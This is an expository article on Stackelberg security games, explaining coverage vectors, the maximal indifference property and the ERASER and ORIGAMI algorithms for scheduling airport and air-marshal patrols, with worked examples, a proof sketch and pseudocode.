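# Maximal indifference and the ORIGAMI algorithms for security games with many targets

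## Security games before 2009 and the move from patrol lists to coverage probabilities

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender has a few guards to protect many targets, and an attacker can study the defender's habits before choosing one target to strike. The model belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Police and security agencies in the United States have used security games since 2007 to schedule patrols at airports, on aircraft and in ports. The solution to a security game is the probability that each target has a guard on a given day.

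A computer can easily find the best probabilities for guarding a handful of targets, but the methods available before 2009 could not cope with thousands. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) introduced several faster methods. The fastest, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference), was run on a game with a million targets. It relies on the fact that, if the guards are interchangeable and there is only one kind of attacker, some optimal defence guards only the targets that attract the attacker most and leaves the attacker indifferent between them. Using this fact first required replacing the list of every possible patrol with one probability per target.

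### Guards, and an attacker who watches

Los Angeles International Airport was the first place to use these games in practice. Its police set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and sent dogs through the terminals, but they had too few officers to watch everything at once. According to *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008), the police used to alternate their checkpoints, so that one active today would be inactive tomorrow. Anyone who watched the roads for a few days could notice the pattern and enter by a road that had been checked the day before.

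The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, has the same problem on a far larger scale. US airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day when Kiekintveld and colleagues wrote, and the service could cover only some of them. The chance that a marshal is on board deters attackers only if they cannot tell which flights have one.

The schedule should therefore be random, but how it is randomized matters a good deal. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) explains the flaws in two simple methods. Giving every target the same chance of a guard wastes guards on places that hardly anyone would attack. Weighting the chances by each target's value is better, but it still ignores the attacker's reaction. If the defender guards the most valuable target heavily enough,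 the attacker moves on to the second most valuable.

In the airport group's calculations, the choice of probabilities mattered more than the number of dogs. For one Friday, sending six dogs to terminals uniformly at random gave the police an expected payoff of −1.47, while sending three dogs with game-theoretic probabilities gave them 1.37. Both figures are calculated from the model and assume an attacker who responds perfectly, so they apply to the airport only if the model's payoffs are about right. There is less evidence from the field. Police made several arrests at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR, the group's software, but Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment.

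The airport began using ARMOR for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November. *IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009) describes a sister program for the air marshals. That program was still being tested in 2009, and the service began using it on a limited basis that October.

### Payoffs, lotteries and commitment

Every target in a security game has four payoffs, one for each player if a guard covers the target when it is attacked and one for each player if no guard does. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, the defender gets 5 for a covered attack and −20 for an uncovered one, while the attacker gets −10 and 30. If a guard covers the target half the time, an attack gives the defender 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5 on average and the attacker 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 = 10. If a guard covers it three quarters of the time, the attacker's average falls to 0 and the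 defender's rises to −1.25.

The two players' payoffs need not be exact opposites, since an attacker may value the publicity even if the police catch them. Most of the literature assumes only that coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker at every target.

A *pure strategy* for the defender is one complete assignment of guards to targets. A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over such assignments. Pita and colleagues describe a small case with three checkpoint sites, A, B and C, and enough officers for two. Site C matters much less than the others, so a plausible lottery gives A and B a 70% chance, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. The software draws one pair for each time slot. Sites A and B therefore each have a checkpoint 85% of the time (70% plus 15%), and C has one 30% of the time (15% plus 15%). The percentages for the three sites add up to 200% because there are always two checkpoints.

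*Commitment* means that the defender settles on a lottery first and the attacker responds to it. Games with this order of moves carry the name of the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, and their players are the leader and the follower. Going first sounds like a handicap when the other side is watching, and with a fixed plan it can be one: a player who has to announce "rock" in rock-paper-scissors loses. Committing to a lottery, however, never leaves the leader worse off in equilibrium than moving at the same time as the follower. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, illustrate the gain with a small game, in which the leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

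| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Top, because Top gives the leader more than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower answers with Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between Top and Bottom, the follower expects 0.5 from Left and 1 from Right. The follower therefore picks Right, and the leader averages 3.5.

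The leader can earn slightly more. If the leader plays Top with probability *p*, the follower gets *p* from Left and 2(1 − *p*) from Right. Right is at least as good as Left when *p* is at most 2/3, and the leader earns 3 + *p* when the follower plays Right. The leader's best choice is therefore *p* = 2/3, for a payoff of about 3.67. But the follower is indifferent at exactly 2/3, and the leader would get only 1.67 if the follower chose Left.

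### Why ties go to the defender

In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to the lottery with the highest expected payoff given how the follower will respond, and the follower picks a best response, by assumption breaking ties in the leader's favor. In the *weak* version, the follower breaks ties against the leader. A weak equilibrium need not exist, and the game above has none, because the leader wants *p* as close to 2/3 as possible without reaching it, and for any such *p* there is always a closer one.

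The usual justification for assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is that the defender can remove the tie by changing its strategy slightly. In the small game, the leader can play Top with probability 0.66 instead of 2/3. The follower then gets 0.66 from Left and 0.68 from Right, so it strictly prefers Right, and the leader still earns 3.66.

The same trick works with guards. Take two guards and four targets, and let both players get 0 when a guard covers the target under attack. The remaining payoffs and one possible choice of coverage are as follows:

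| Target | Coverage | Attacker's payoff if uncovered | Attacker's expected payoff | Defender's payoff if uncovered | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 4 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | −20 | −8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 | −5 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.2 | −5 | −4 |

The *attack set* is the set of targets that give the attacker the highest expected payoff. Here it contains targets 1 and 2, which give 4 each. The defender would rather lose 2 at target 1 than 8 at target 2. Lowering the coverage of target 1 from 0.8 to 0.799 raises the attacker's payoff there to 4.02, so the attacker strictly prefers target 1. This change increases the defender's loss at target 1 by 0.01.

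Ties of this kind are normal in security games, because an efficient defender takes coverage away from any target that has more than it needs until several targets are equally attractive to the attacker. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one guard and four targets, all of which tie at the optimum. The defender wants the attacker to choose the second target, and can induce this by moving a small amount of coverage from it to the other three. This argument requires a defender who can move coverage freely between any two targets, and the paper also shows that it can fail when guards must follow fixed schedules.

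It also needs a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs exactly. If the attacker in the table values target 2 at 10.1 instead of 10, the target's expected value to the attacker is 4.04. The attacker then chooses target 2 even after the small adjustment, and the defender loses 8 instead of the predicted 2 or so. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) shows formally that a slight error about the attacker can greatly harm the defender, even when there is only one defender. A bigger adjustment gives some protection. Coverage of 0.79 at target 1 raises its expected value to the attacker to 4.2, so the attacker still chooses it despite the error, and the defender's payoff falls by only 0.1.

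Favourable tie-breaking has a more basic difficulty when there are several independent defenders. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) points out that the assumption must then specify which defender the attacker favours. For a single defender, it remains the standard convention, and *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) adopts it as such.

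### Listing every patrol

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method for computing the best lottery for the leader to commit to. For each of the follower's actions, the method finds the lottery that gives the leader the highest payoff among those that make that action a best response. It then keeps the best of these lotteries. The leader's payoff and the best-response conditions are both linear in the lottery's probabilities, so each search is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

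The small game requires two of these linear programs, one for each follower action. Left is a best response when *p* is at least 2/3, and the leader then gets 1 + *p*, which is at most 2. Right is a best response when *p* is at most 2/3, and the leader can then get 3.67, so the leader aims for Right. In a security game, the follower's actions are the targets, so *T* targets require *T* linear programs.

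The airport police also did not know what kind of attacker they faced. A well-funded terrorist group and an amateur have different payoffs. The older method merges all the attacker types into one composite attacker, whose actions are all the combinations of the types' actions. Four types with eight actions each become a single attacker with 8⁴ = 4,096 actions. Paruchuri and colleagues avoided this merger with DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), the algorithm used in ARMOR. DOBSS maximizes the defender's average payoff, weighted by how likely each type is, in a single *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP). This is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, in this case yes-or-no variables that mark which action each attacker type takes. The problem with several types is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as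 types are added, but DOBSS could handle the four types that the airport needed.

DOBSS and the linear programs of Conitzer and Sandholm use a separate variable for every possible assignment of guards. This was manageable at the airport, where the largest game, for the dogs, had 784 assignments. (That is more than the 28 ways to choose six terminals out of eight, so the list must have recorded more than which terminals had a dog.) But the number of assignments can grow very quickly with the number of targets, and the air marshals had thousands of flights to consider. In general, *m* interchangeable guards can cover *T* targets in "*T* choose *m*" ways, that is, *T*! / (*m*! (*T* − *m*)!). Two guards and four targets give 6 assignments. Ten guards and 100 targets give 1.7 × 10¹³, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take nearly 140 terabytes.

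### One probability per target

Kiekintveld and colleagues got rid of the list by asking which features of an assignment affect payoffs. The attacker strikes one target, and each player's payoff depends on which target it is and whether a guard covers it, regardless of where the other guards are. In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues give the example of an airport where the police lose the same amount from a successful attack on terminal 1 whether their dog was at terminal 2 or terminal 3.

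All that matters about a lottery, then, is how often it covers each target. These probabilities form the *coverage vector*, c₁, c₂, …, with one entry per target. With two guards and four targets there are six possible pairs. If x₁₂ is the probability of guarding targets 1 and 2 together, and likewise for the other pairs, then

```
c₁ = x₁₂ + x₁₃ + x₁₄
c₂ = x₁₂ + x₂₃ + x₂₄
c₃ = x₁₃ + x₂₃ + x₃₄
c₄ = x₁₄ + x₂₄ + x₃₄
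```

Each pair occurs in two of the lines, so the four coverage probabilities add up to 2, the number of guards. They add up to less if a guard sometimes stays idle.

Write Dᶜ(t) and Dᵘ(t) for the defender's covered and uncovered payoffs at target t, and Aᶜ(t) and Aᵘ(t) for the attacker's. The expected payoffs from an attack on t are then

```
D(t) = cₜ · Dᶜ(t) + (1 − cₜ) · Dᵘ(t)
A(t) = cₜ · Aᶜ(t) + (1 − cₜ) · Aᵘ(t)
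```

With 100 targets and 10 guards, describing the game with coverage probabilities takes 100 probabilities and 400 payoffs, whereas listing every patrol takes about 1.7 × 10¹³ probabilities and 1.7 × 10¹⁵ payoffs for each player.

The saving depends on assuming that any guard can go to any target, all guards are equally good, a second guard at the same target adds nothing, and the attacker strikes only once. Suppose each of four targets has coverage 0.5. The defender could achieve this by guarding either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4 with equal probability, or by choosing among all six pairs with equal probability. Both lotteries have the same coverage vector, so an attacker with one strike faces the same odds under either. But an attacker who could hit targets 1 and 2 together would find both unguarded half the time under the first lottery and one time in six under the second.

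### From probabilities back to patrols

Police officers cannot patrol with a list of probabilities, so somebody has to turn the coverage vector back into actual assignments. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that if every cₜ lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to the whole number *m*, some lottery over real assignments produces exactly these probabilities.

Their proof is geometric. Each coverage vector is a point in *T*-dimensional space. The permitted vectors form a solid with flat faces and corners, and every point of such a solid is a weighted average of its corners. It is therefore enough to show that every corner is an actual assignment of guards to targets. A corner is a point where *T* independent constraints hold with equality. One requires the entries to add up to *m*, and the other *T* − 1 each fix an entry at 0 or 1. The remaining entry equals *m* minus a whole number, so it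 is also whole and must be 0 or 1. The corner therefore has *m* ones and zeros elsewhere, so it assigns *m* guards to *m* different targets. The weights in the average are the probabilities of the lottery.

The paper suggests finding the weights by solving the equations between the xs and the cs with a linear program. Done directly, this brings back the long list, since the program has one variable for each assignment. A simpler method avoids the list by laying the targets end to end along a ruler *m* units long, where each target takes up a stretch as long as its coverage probability. The method then draws a single random number *u* between 0 and 1 and sends guards to the targets at positions *u*, *u* + 1, *u* + 2 and so on up to *u* + *m* − 1. No stretch is longer than 1, so no target gets two guards. As *u* runs from 0 to 1, the *m* positions together cover the whole ruler exactly once,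 so each target gets a guard with a probability equal to the length of its stretch. This construction gives a second proof of the theorem and can also be used to choose each day's patrol.

For the coverage in the earlier table, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the ruler is 2 units long. Target 1 runs from 0 to 0.8, target 2 from 0.8 to 1.4, target 3 from 1.4 to 1.8 and target 4 from 1.8 to 2. The draw works out like this:

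| Random number *u* | Guard at position *u* | Guard at position *u* + 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | target 1 | target 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | target 1 | target 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | target 2 | target 4 | 0.2 |

Target 1 has a guard with probability 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, target 2 with 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and targets 3 and 4 with 0.4 and 0.2, as required. The lottery uses three of the six pairs, and in general the ruler method never uses more than *T* different assignments, however many exist. If the coverage adds up to less than *m*, the end of the ruler stays empty, and a guard whose position falls there is not assigned to any target.

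The draw is rather regular, which is a weakness in practice. Someone who sees a guard at target 4 can infer that the other guard is at target 2 and that targets 1 and 3 are open. This does no harm in the model, where the attacker knows the odds but not the day's draw. Outside the model, it would be wise to shuffle the order of the targets on the ruler before each draw, which doesn't change the coverage probabilities.

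### ERASER

The first algorithm that Kiekintveld and colleagues built to choose the probabilities in the compact model is ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of SEcurity Resources). Like DOBSS, it is a MILP, but it has one coverage probability cₜ per target instead of one variable per assignment. It also has a binary variable aₜ for each target, equal to 1 if the attacker strikes there, and two variables, *d* and *k*, whose values in the solution are the defender's and the attacker's expected payoffs. Z is a constant much larger than any payoff in the game.

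```
maximize d, subject to

one attack:         aₜ is 0 or 1 for every t, and the aₜ add up to 1
resource limit:     0 ≤ cₜ ≤ 1 for every t, and the cₜ add up to at most m
defender's payoff:  d − D(t) ≤ (1 − aₜ) · Z       for every t
attacker's payoff:  0 ≤ k − A(t) ≤ (1 − aₜ) · Z   for every t
```

The one-attack constraint makes the attacker choose a single target. This loses no generality, because an attacker willing to randomize over several targets would do equally well attacking any one of them. The resource limit ensures, by the theorem above, that *m* guards can deliver the coverage.

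The other two constraints use Z as a switch. At the target under attack, aₜ is 1, so the right-hand side of the defender's constraint is 0 and *d* can be no larger than D(t). Since the program maximizes *d*, *d* equals D(t), the defender's payoff at that target. At every other target, aₜ is 0 and the right-hand side is Z, which is so large that the constraint has no effect.

The left half of the attacker's constraint requires *k* to be at least A(t) at every target, so *k* is at least the attacker's best payoff anywhere. The right half applies only at the target under attack, where it requires *k* to be at most A(t). Both can hold only if that target gives the attacker the highest payoff available, which means it is in the attack set. With the coverage from the earlier table, the left half makes *k* at least 4. An attack on target 3, worth 3 to the attacker, would require *k* to be at most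 3, so it is infeasible. Attacks on targets 1 and 2 are both consistent with *k* = 4. Because ERASER maximizes *d* over the aₜ as well as the coverage, it selects target 1, where *d* is −2, over target 2, where *d* is −8. This produces the favourable tie-breaking of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium without a separate constraint.

ERASER can also improve on that coverage. The best defence for the four-target game covers the targets with probabilities 5/6, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/6, which cuts the defender's expected loss from 2 to about 1.67. The attacker's expected payoff is then 3.33 at all four targets, although the program does not require these payoffs to be equal.

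ERASER is slow on large games because it has a yes-or-no variable for every target. Solvers usually begin by letting these variables take fractional values, which quickly gives an upper limit on *d*. But if the attack is spread evenly over 1,000 targets, each aₜ is 0.001, the right-hand sides are 99.9% of Z, and the limit is too loose to be useful. The solver then has to split the problem into cases according to which target the attacker strikes. There are only *T* cases, each an ordinary linear program, so the work grows much more slowly than the list of patrols did. But every case involves the coverage of all *T* targets at once, and ERASER took about 13 minutes to solve a game with 3,000 targets. It also doesn't use the assumption that coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

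## The maximal indifference property: why covering only the most attractive targets is optimal

The assumption that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker there makes a much faster method possible. Kiekintveld and colleagues write it as a pair of strict inequalities:

```
Dᶜ(t) > Dᵘ(t)   and   Aᶜ(t) < Aᵘ(t)   for every target t
```

Under this assumption, there is always an optimal defence with the *maximal indifference property*. The defender pushes the attacker's best payoff as low as the guards allow. Every target that could give the attacker at least that much ends up tied at that payoff, and no other target gets any coverage.

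The assumption is weaker than it may look, because it only compares a player's two payoffs at the same target. A failed attack can still be worth a lot to the attacker, as long as a successful one would be worth more. *Refinement of Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games* (An, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) points out that airports and government buildings may therefore attract attackers despite their heavy security. Both players can also gain from the same change, as when an attacker switches from a sensitive, heavily defended target to an undefended one that the defender hardly values (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*).

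### Three observations

Suppose a defender with one guard has to protect a stadium, a railway station and a waterworks from an attacker who mainly wants publicity:

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium | 10 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Station | 8 | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| Waterworks | 3 | −2 | −50 | 0 |

The waterworks matters most to the defender and least to the attacker. Kiekintveld and colleagues make three observations that together determine where the guard should go.

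*Coverage outside the attack set is wasted.* If the guard spends every day at the waterworks, the attacker strikes the stadium for a payoff of 10 and the defender loses 5, the same outcome as with no guard at all. Covering a target that the attacker already passes over only makes it less attractive, so the attacker's choice and both players' payoffs stay the same.

Enlarging the attack set cannot hurt the defender as long as the targets already in it keep their coverage. By convention, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so the attacker chooses a target added to the tie only if the defender prefers it.

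*Holding the attacker down to a given payoff requires a minimum of coverage on each tempting target.* Let *k* again be the attacker's highest expected payoff. A target whose uncovered payoff is above *k* needs enough coverage to bring its expected payoff down to *k*. Setting A(t), the attacker's expected payoff at the target, equal to *k* and solving for the coverage gives

```
cₜ = (Aᵘ(t) − k) / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t))
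```

The numerator is how much the attacker's payoff has to fall, and the denominator is how much a full-time guard would lower it. To hold the attacker to 4, for instance, the defender must lower the attacker's payoff at the stadium by 6 out of a possible 10, which requires coverage of at least 0.6. A target whose uncovered payoff is *k* or lower needs no guard.

### One number instead of a whole vector

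The defender therefore doesn't have to choose the coverage probabilities separately. Once *k* is fixed, the formula gives the coverage of every target worth more than *k*, and all the others get zero. Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, note that the total coverage required falls as *k* rises. A lower *k* needs more guards, so the task is to find the lowest *k* that the defender can afford. For the three targets above, the formula gives:

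| Attacker's payoff level *k* | Stadium | Station | Waterworks | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2 |

One guard can lower *k* to 4. The attacker then gets 4 at the stadium (0.4 × 10) and 4 at the station (0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2), compared with 3 at the unguarded waterworks. The defender loses 2 on average if the stadium is attacked and 6 if the station is, so under the tie-breaking rule the attacker chooses the stadium.

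The targets enter the attack set in descending order of their uncovered payoff to the attacker. As *k* falls from 10, the station joins the stadium when *k* reaches 8, and the waterworks joins them when it reaches 3. The covered payoffs determine how much coverage each target needs once it has joined, but not the order in which targets join. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, find a similar ordering in a different game, where the attacker strikes several targets and both players move at once. In equilibrium, every target that the attacker may strike has an uncovered payoff to the attacker at least as high as that of any target both players ignore.

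Each target that joins the attack set increases the coverage needed to lower *k* further, because the defender has to add coverage to every member at once to keep them tied. Lowering *k* by 1 takes 0.1 of a guard while the stadium is alone in the set, 0.2 once the station has joined and 0.4 once the waterworks has. The first guard therefore brings *k* down from 10 to 4, and a second would bring it down only to 1.

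If the defender knows which targets are in the attack set, it can calculate *k* directly. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing the Game to Play*, a study of defenders who can also alter the attacker's payoffs, give the formula. With both sums running over the attack set, it is

```
k = [ Σ Aᵘ(t) / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t))  −  m ]  /  Σ 1 / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t))
```

For the stadium and the station with one guard, this gives (1 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.1 + 0.1) = 4, as in the table. But the attack set itself depends on *k*, so ORIGAMI adds targets in the order just described until it can add no more.

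### When guards are left over

The formula for *k* assumes that the guards run out before *k* reaches any target's covered payoff to the attacker, Aᶜ(t). The value of *k* cannot fall below that payoff, because even a full-time guard lowers the attacker's payoff at a target only to Aᶜ(t).

An and colleagues give an example with two guards and three targets:

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
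|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The attacker can always get 8 by striking target 3, even when a guard is certain to be there. So *k* stops at 8, where target 3 has full coverage, target 1 has coverage of 1/3 and target 2 has none. This uses one and a third of the two guards. The attacker strikes target 3, the defender gets 6, and within the model the remaining two thirds of a guard can go unused.

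Outside the model, the defender would do well to use the spare coverage. An and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot strike target 3, perhaps because of a cancelled flight or a visa problem. If the defender has put all the spare coverage on target 1, the attacker moves to the unguarded target 2 and the defender gets 2. If the defender has split it so that target 1 has coverage 0.75 and target 2 has 0.25, the attacker is indifferent between them and the defender gets 3.75. Leaving the spare coverage unused gives 3.33. All three plans are optimal against the attacker in the model, so the defender can choose among them for robustness without lowering its payoff in the model.

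Spare coverage can also do harm within the model, which is why the attack set should be as large as possible. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, two guards protect four targets, and the two that matter have these payoffs:

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |

The other two targets are worth at most 1 to the attacker. The lowest possible *k* is 3, which takes a full-time guard at target 2 and a coverage of 2/3 at target 1. The attacker is then indifferent between the two and strikes target 1, which gives the defender 9.67. A third of a guard is left over. If the defender adds it to target 1, the attacker's best payoff is still 3, but it is available only at target 2, so the attacker goes there and the defender gets −2. The defender should therefore not only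 minimize *k* but also give each tied target exactly the coverage in the formula, so that every target that can be in the attack set stays in it.

### Why no other plan does better

The lowest-*k* plan is the coverage that the formula gives for the lowest feasible *k*. A level *k* is feasible if it is at least as high as the attacker's covered payoff at every target and requires total coverage of at most *m*. To prove that this plan is optimal, we compare it with an arbitrary rival plan. Let *k′* be the attacker's best payoff under the rival plan, and let *s* be the target the attacker strikes.

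1. **The rival's level *k′* is at least *k*.** The rival plan holds the attacker to *k′*, so every target has at least the coverage that the formula requires for *k′*. The rival plan also stays within the *m* guards, and no plan can push the attacker below a covered payoff. So *k′* is affordable, and *k* is the lowest affordable level.
2. **Target *s* is also in the attack set of the lowest-*k* plan.** The attacker gets *k′* at *s* under the rival plan, and guards can only reduce what a target is worth to the attacker. The uncovered payoff of *s* is therefore at least *k′*, and hence at least *k*. The lowest-*k* plan brings every such target to exactly *k*.
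3. **The rival plan gives *s* no more coverage than the lowest-*k* plan does.** The attacker gets *k′* at *s* under the rival plan and *k*, which is no higher, under the lowest-*k* plan. Since coverage hurts the attacker, the lowest-*k* plan must have at least as much of it there.
4. **The defender does no better under the rival plan.** Since coverage helps the defender, an attack on *s* is at least as good for the defender under the lowest-*k* plan as under the rival. The attacker may strike a different target in the attack set instead, but only if the defender likes that at least as much.

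Suppose the defender in the stadium example moves 0.1 of coverage from the stadium to the waterworks. Coverage at the stadium falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which raises the attacker's payoff there from 4 to 5. The attacker now strictly prefers the stadium, and the defender's expected loss rises from 2 to 2.5. The extra coverage at the waterworks doesn't reduce this loss because the attacker wasn't going there.

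Kiekintveld and colleagues' proof of this result (their Theorem 3) is longer. They compare ORIGAMI's coverage with an optimal solution to ERASER in two cases, when the guards run out and when some target reaches full coverage. In each case, they show that no feasible plan can draw the attacker to a target outside ORIGAMI's attack set, and that no plan improves the defender's payoff inside it. The argument above doesn't need separate cases, because running out of guards and reaching full coverage both prevent *k* from going any lower.

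It also shows that every optimal plan, including any that leaves coverage outside the attack set, must hold the attacker to the same lowest *k*. If *k′* is higher than *k*, then *s* has strictly more coverage in the lowest-*k* plan, so the defender does strictly better there. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this result by contradiction for a wider class of games, as a step toward comparing commitment with Nash and minimax strategies.

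Usually there is only one optimal plan. An and colleagues show that if no target in the attack set has full coverage, an optimal plan uses all the guards and leaves everything outside the set uncovered. If it covered anything outside the set, the defender could move a little of that coverage to the targets inside and do better while keeping them tied. Several optimal plans exist only when *k* stops at a covered payoff with coverage left over, as in the examples with leftover guards.

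### The defender's payoffs only break the tie

The coverage formula does not include the defender's payoffs. Lerma and colleagues state that the defender can find an optimal defence without considering them. The defender only needs to minimize the attacker's best payoff and then make as many targets as possible tie at that level. The defender's payoffs matter only afterwards, when they determine which tied target the attacker strikes.

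If the defender lost 20 instead of 5 from an attack on the unguarded stadium, the best coverage would still be 0.6 for the stadium and 0.4 for the station. The defender's expected loss would be 8 at the stadium and 6 at the station, so the attack would move to the station.

This is unsurprising in a zero-sum game, where the defender gains whatever the attacker loses, but it also holds in an example from Korzhyk and colleagues that is far from zero-sum. One guard protects three targets. The attacker gets 1 for a successful attack on any of them and 0 for a failed one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and 0 if the attack succeeds.

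A cautious defender might want the same expected payoff whichever target is attacked, which requires covering the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. This guarantees the defender 6/11, or about 0.55. The attacker sees these probabilities and attacks the third target, where the guard is least likely to be, so the defender gets no more than that. The lowest-*k* plan ignores the defender's payoffs and covers each target with probability 1/3. The attacker is then indifferent and, under the usual convention, attacks the third target, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 3 × 1/3 = 1.

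The defender does not gain by steering the attacker more firmly, for example by leaving a target exposed because an attack there would do little damage. As step 3 of the proof shows, the defender can make a target more attractive only by taking coverage away from it, which leaves less protection on a target that was already in the tie or could have been.

The defender's payoffs affect how much the defender loses by misjudging the attacker's payoffs, especially when a valuable target has no guard. If an attack on the unguarded waterworks is worth 4.1 to the attacker rather than the assumed 3, the attacker strikes there and the defender loses 50 instead of 2.

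### If a guard could attract the attacker

The proof relies on the payoff assumption that coverage hurts the attacker (step 3) and helps the defender (step 4). Lerma and colleagues warn that when this assumption fails, minimizing the attacker's payoff and making the tie as large as possible no longer guarantee an optimal defence.

Two targets are enough to show this. Suppose the attacker wants a confrontation with the police, so that a police post is worth more to the attacker with an officer in it. The other target is an ordinary warehouse, and there is one guard:

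| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police post | 4 | 8 | −10 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 6 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

With no guards anywhere, the attacker attacks the warehouse for a payoff of 6, and the post is outside the attack set. A full-time guard at the post still helps the defender, although coverage outside the attack set ought to be wasted. The guard raises the post's value to the attacker from 4 to 8, which draws the attack to the post, where the defender loses nothing.

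The lowest-*k* plan is much worse for the defender than guarding the post full-time. The attacker can always get at least 4 at the post, and the defender can hold the attacker to 4 by leaving the post empty and covering the warehouse a third of the time, which makes the two targets tie. The defender expects to lose 10 at the post and 6.67 at the warehouse, so the attack falls on the warehouse. Guarding the post full-time doubles the attacker's payoff to 8 but reduces the defender's loss to zero. This plan has both a higher *k* and more coverage at the attacked target, which step 3 rules out when coverage hurts the attacker. ERASER would still find the better plan, since it compares the defender's payoffs directly.

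## The ORIGAMI algorithm of 2009, step by step

When coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker at every target, the defender only has to minimize *k*, the attacker's best expected payoff, with the guards available. ORIGAMI starts with no guards and lowers *k* until the guards run out or some target has a guard full-time. Between one target's uncovered payoff and the next, the set of tied targets stays the same, and the coverage each needs rises at a constant rate as *k* falls. The algorithm can therefore jump straight to the next target's uncovered payoff and calculate how much extra coverage that requires.

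### The loop

Kiekintveld and colleagues build up the attack set one target at a time:

1. Sort the targets by their uncovered payoff to the attacker, highest first. The attack set begins with the top target alone, and *k* is that target's uncovered payoff.
2. Take the next target on the list. For every target already in the attack set, work out how much more coverage would bring the attacker's payoff down to the next target's uncovered payoff.
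3. If there are enough guards for this, and no target would need more than a full-time guard, add the coverage. The next target now ties with the others and joins the attack set. Go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop adding targets. Share the remaining coverage among the targets in the attack set so that they stay tied, until nothing is left or one of them has a full-time guard.

The shares in step 4 are usually unequal. Lowering the attacker's payoff at target t by 1 takes 1 / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t)) of a guard, so each target's share is proportional to that number. A target where a guard greatly reduces the attacker's payoff needs only a small share.

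The same steps in pseudocode, where *s* is the number of targets in the attack set, are as follows:

```
sort the targets so that Aᵘ(1) ≥ Aᵘ(2) ≥ … ≥ Aᵘ(T)
c(t) ← 0 for every t
left ← m,  s ← 1,  k ← Aᵘ(1)

while s < T:
    next ← Aᵘ(s + 1)
    if Aᶜ(t) > next for some t ≤ s:  leave the loop
    for t ≤ s:  extra(t) ← (Aᵘ(t) − next) / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t)) − c(t)
    if the extra(t) add up to more than left:  leave the loop
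    for t ≤ s:  c(t) ← c(t) + extra(t)
    left ← left − (sum of the extra(t))
    k ← next,  s ← s + 1

for t ≤ s:  ratio(t) ← 1 / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t))
k ← k − left / (sum of the ratio(t))
k ← the larger of k and the highest Aᶜ(t) among t ≤ s
for t ≤ s:  c(t) ← (Aᵘ(t) − k) · ratio(t)
```

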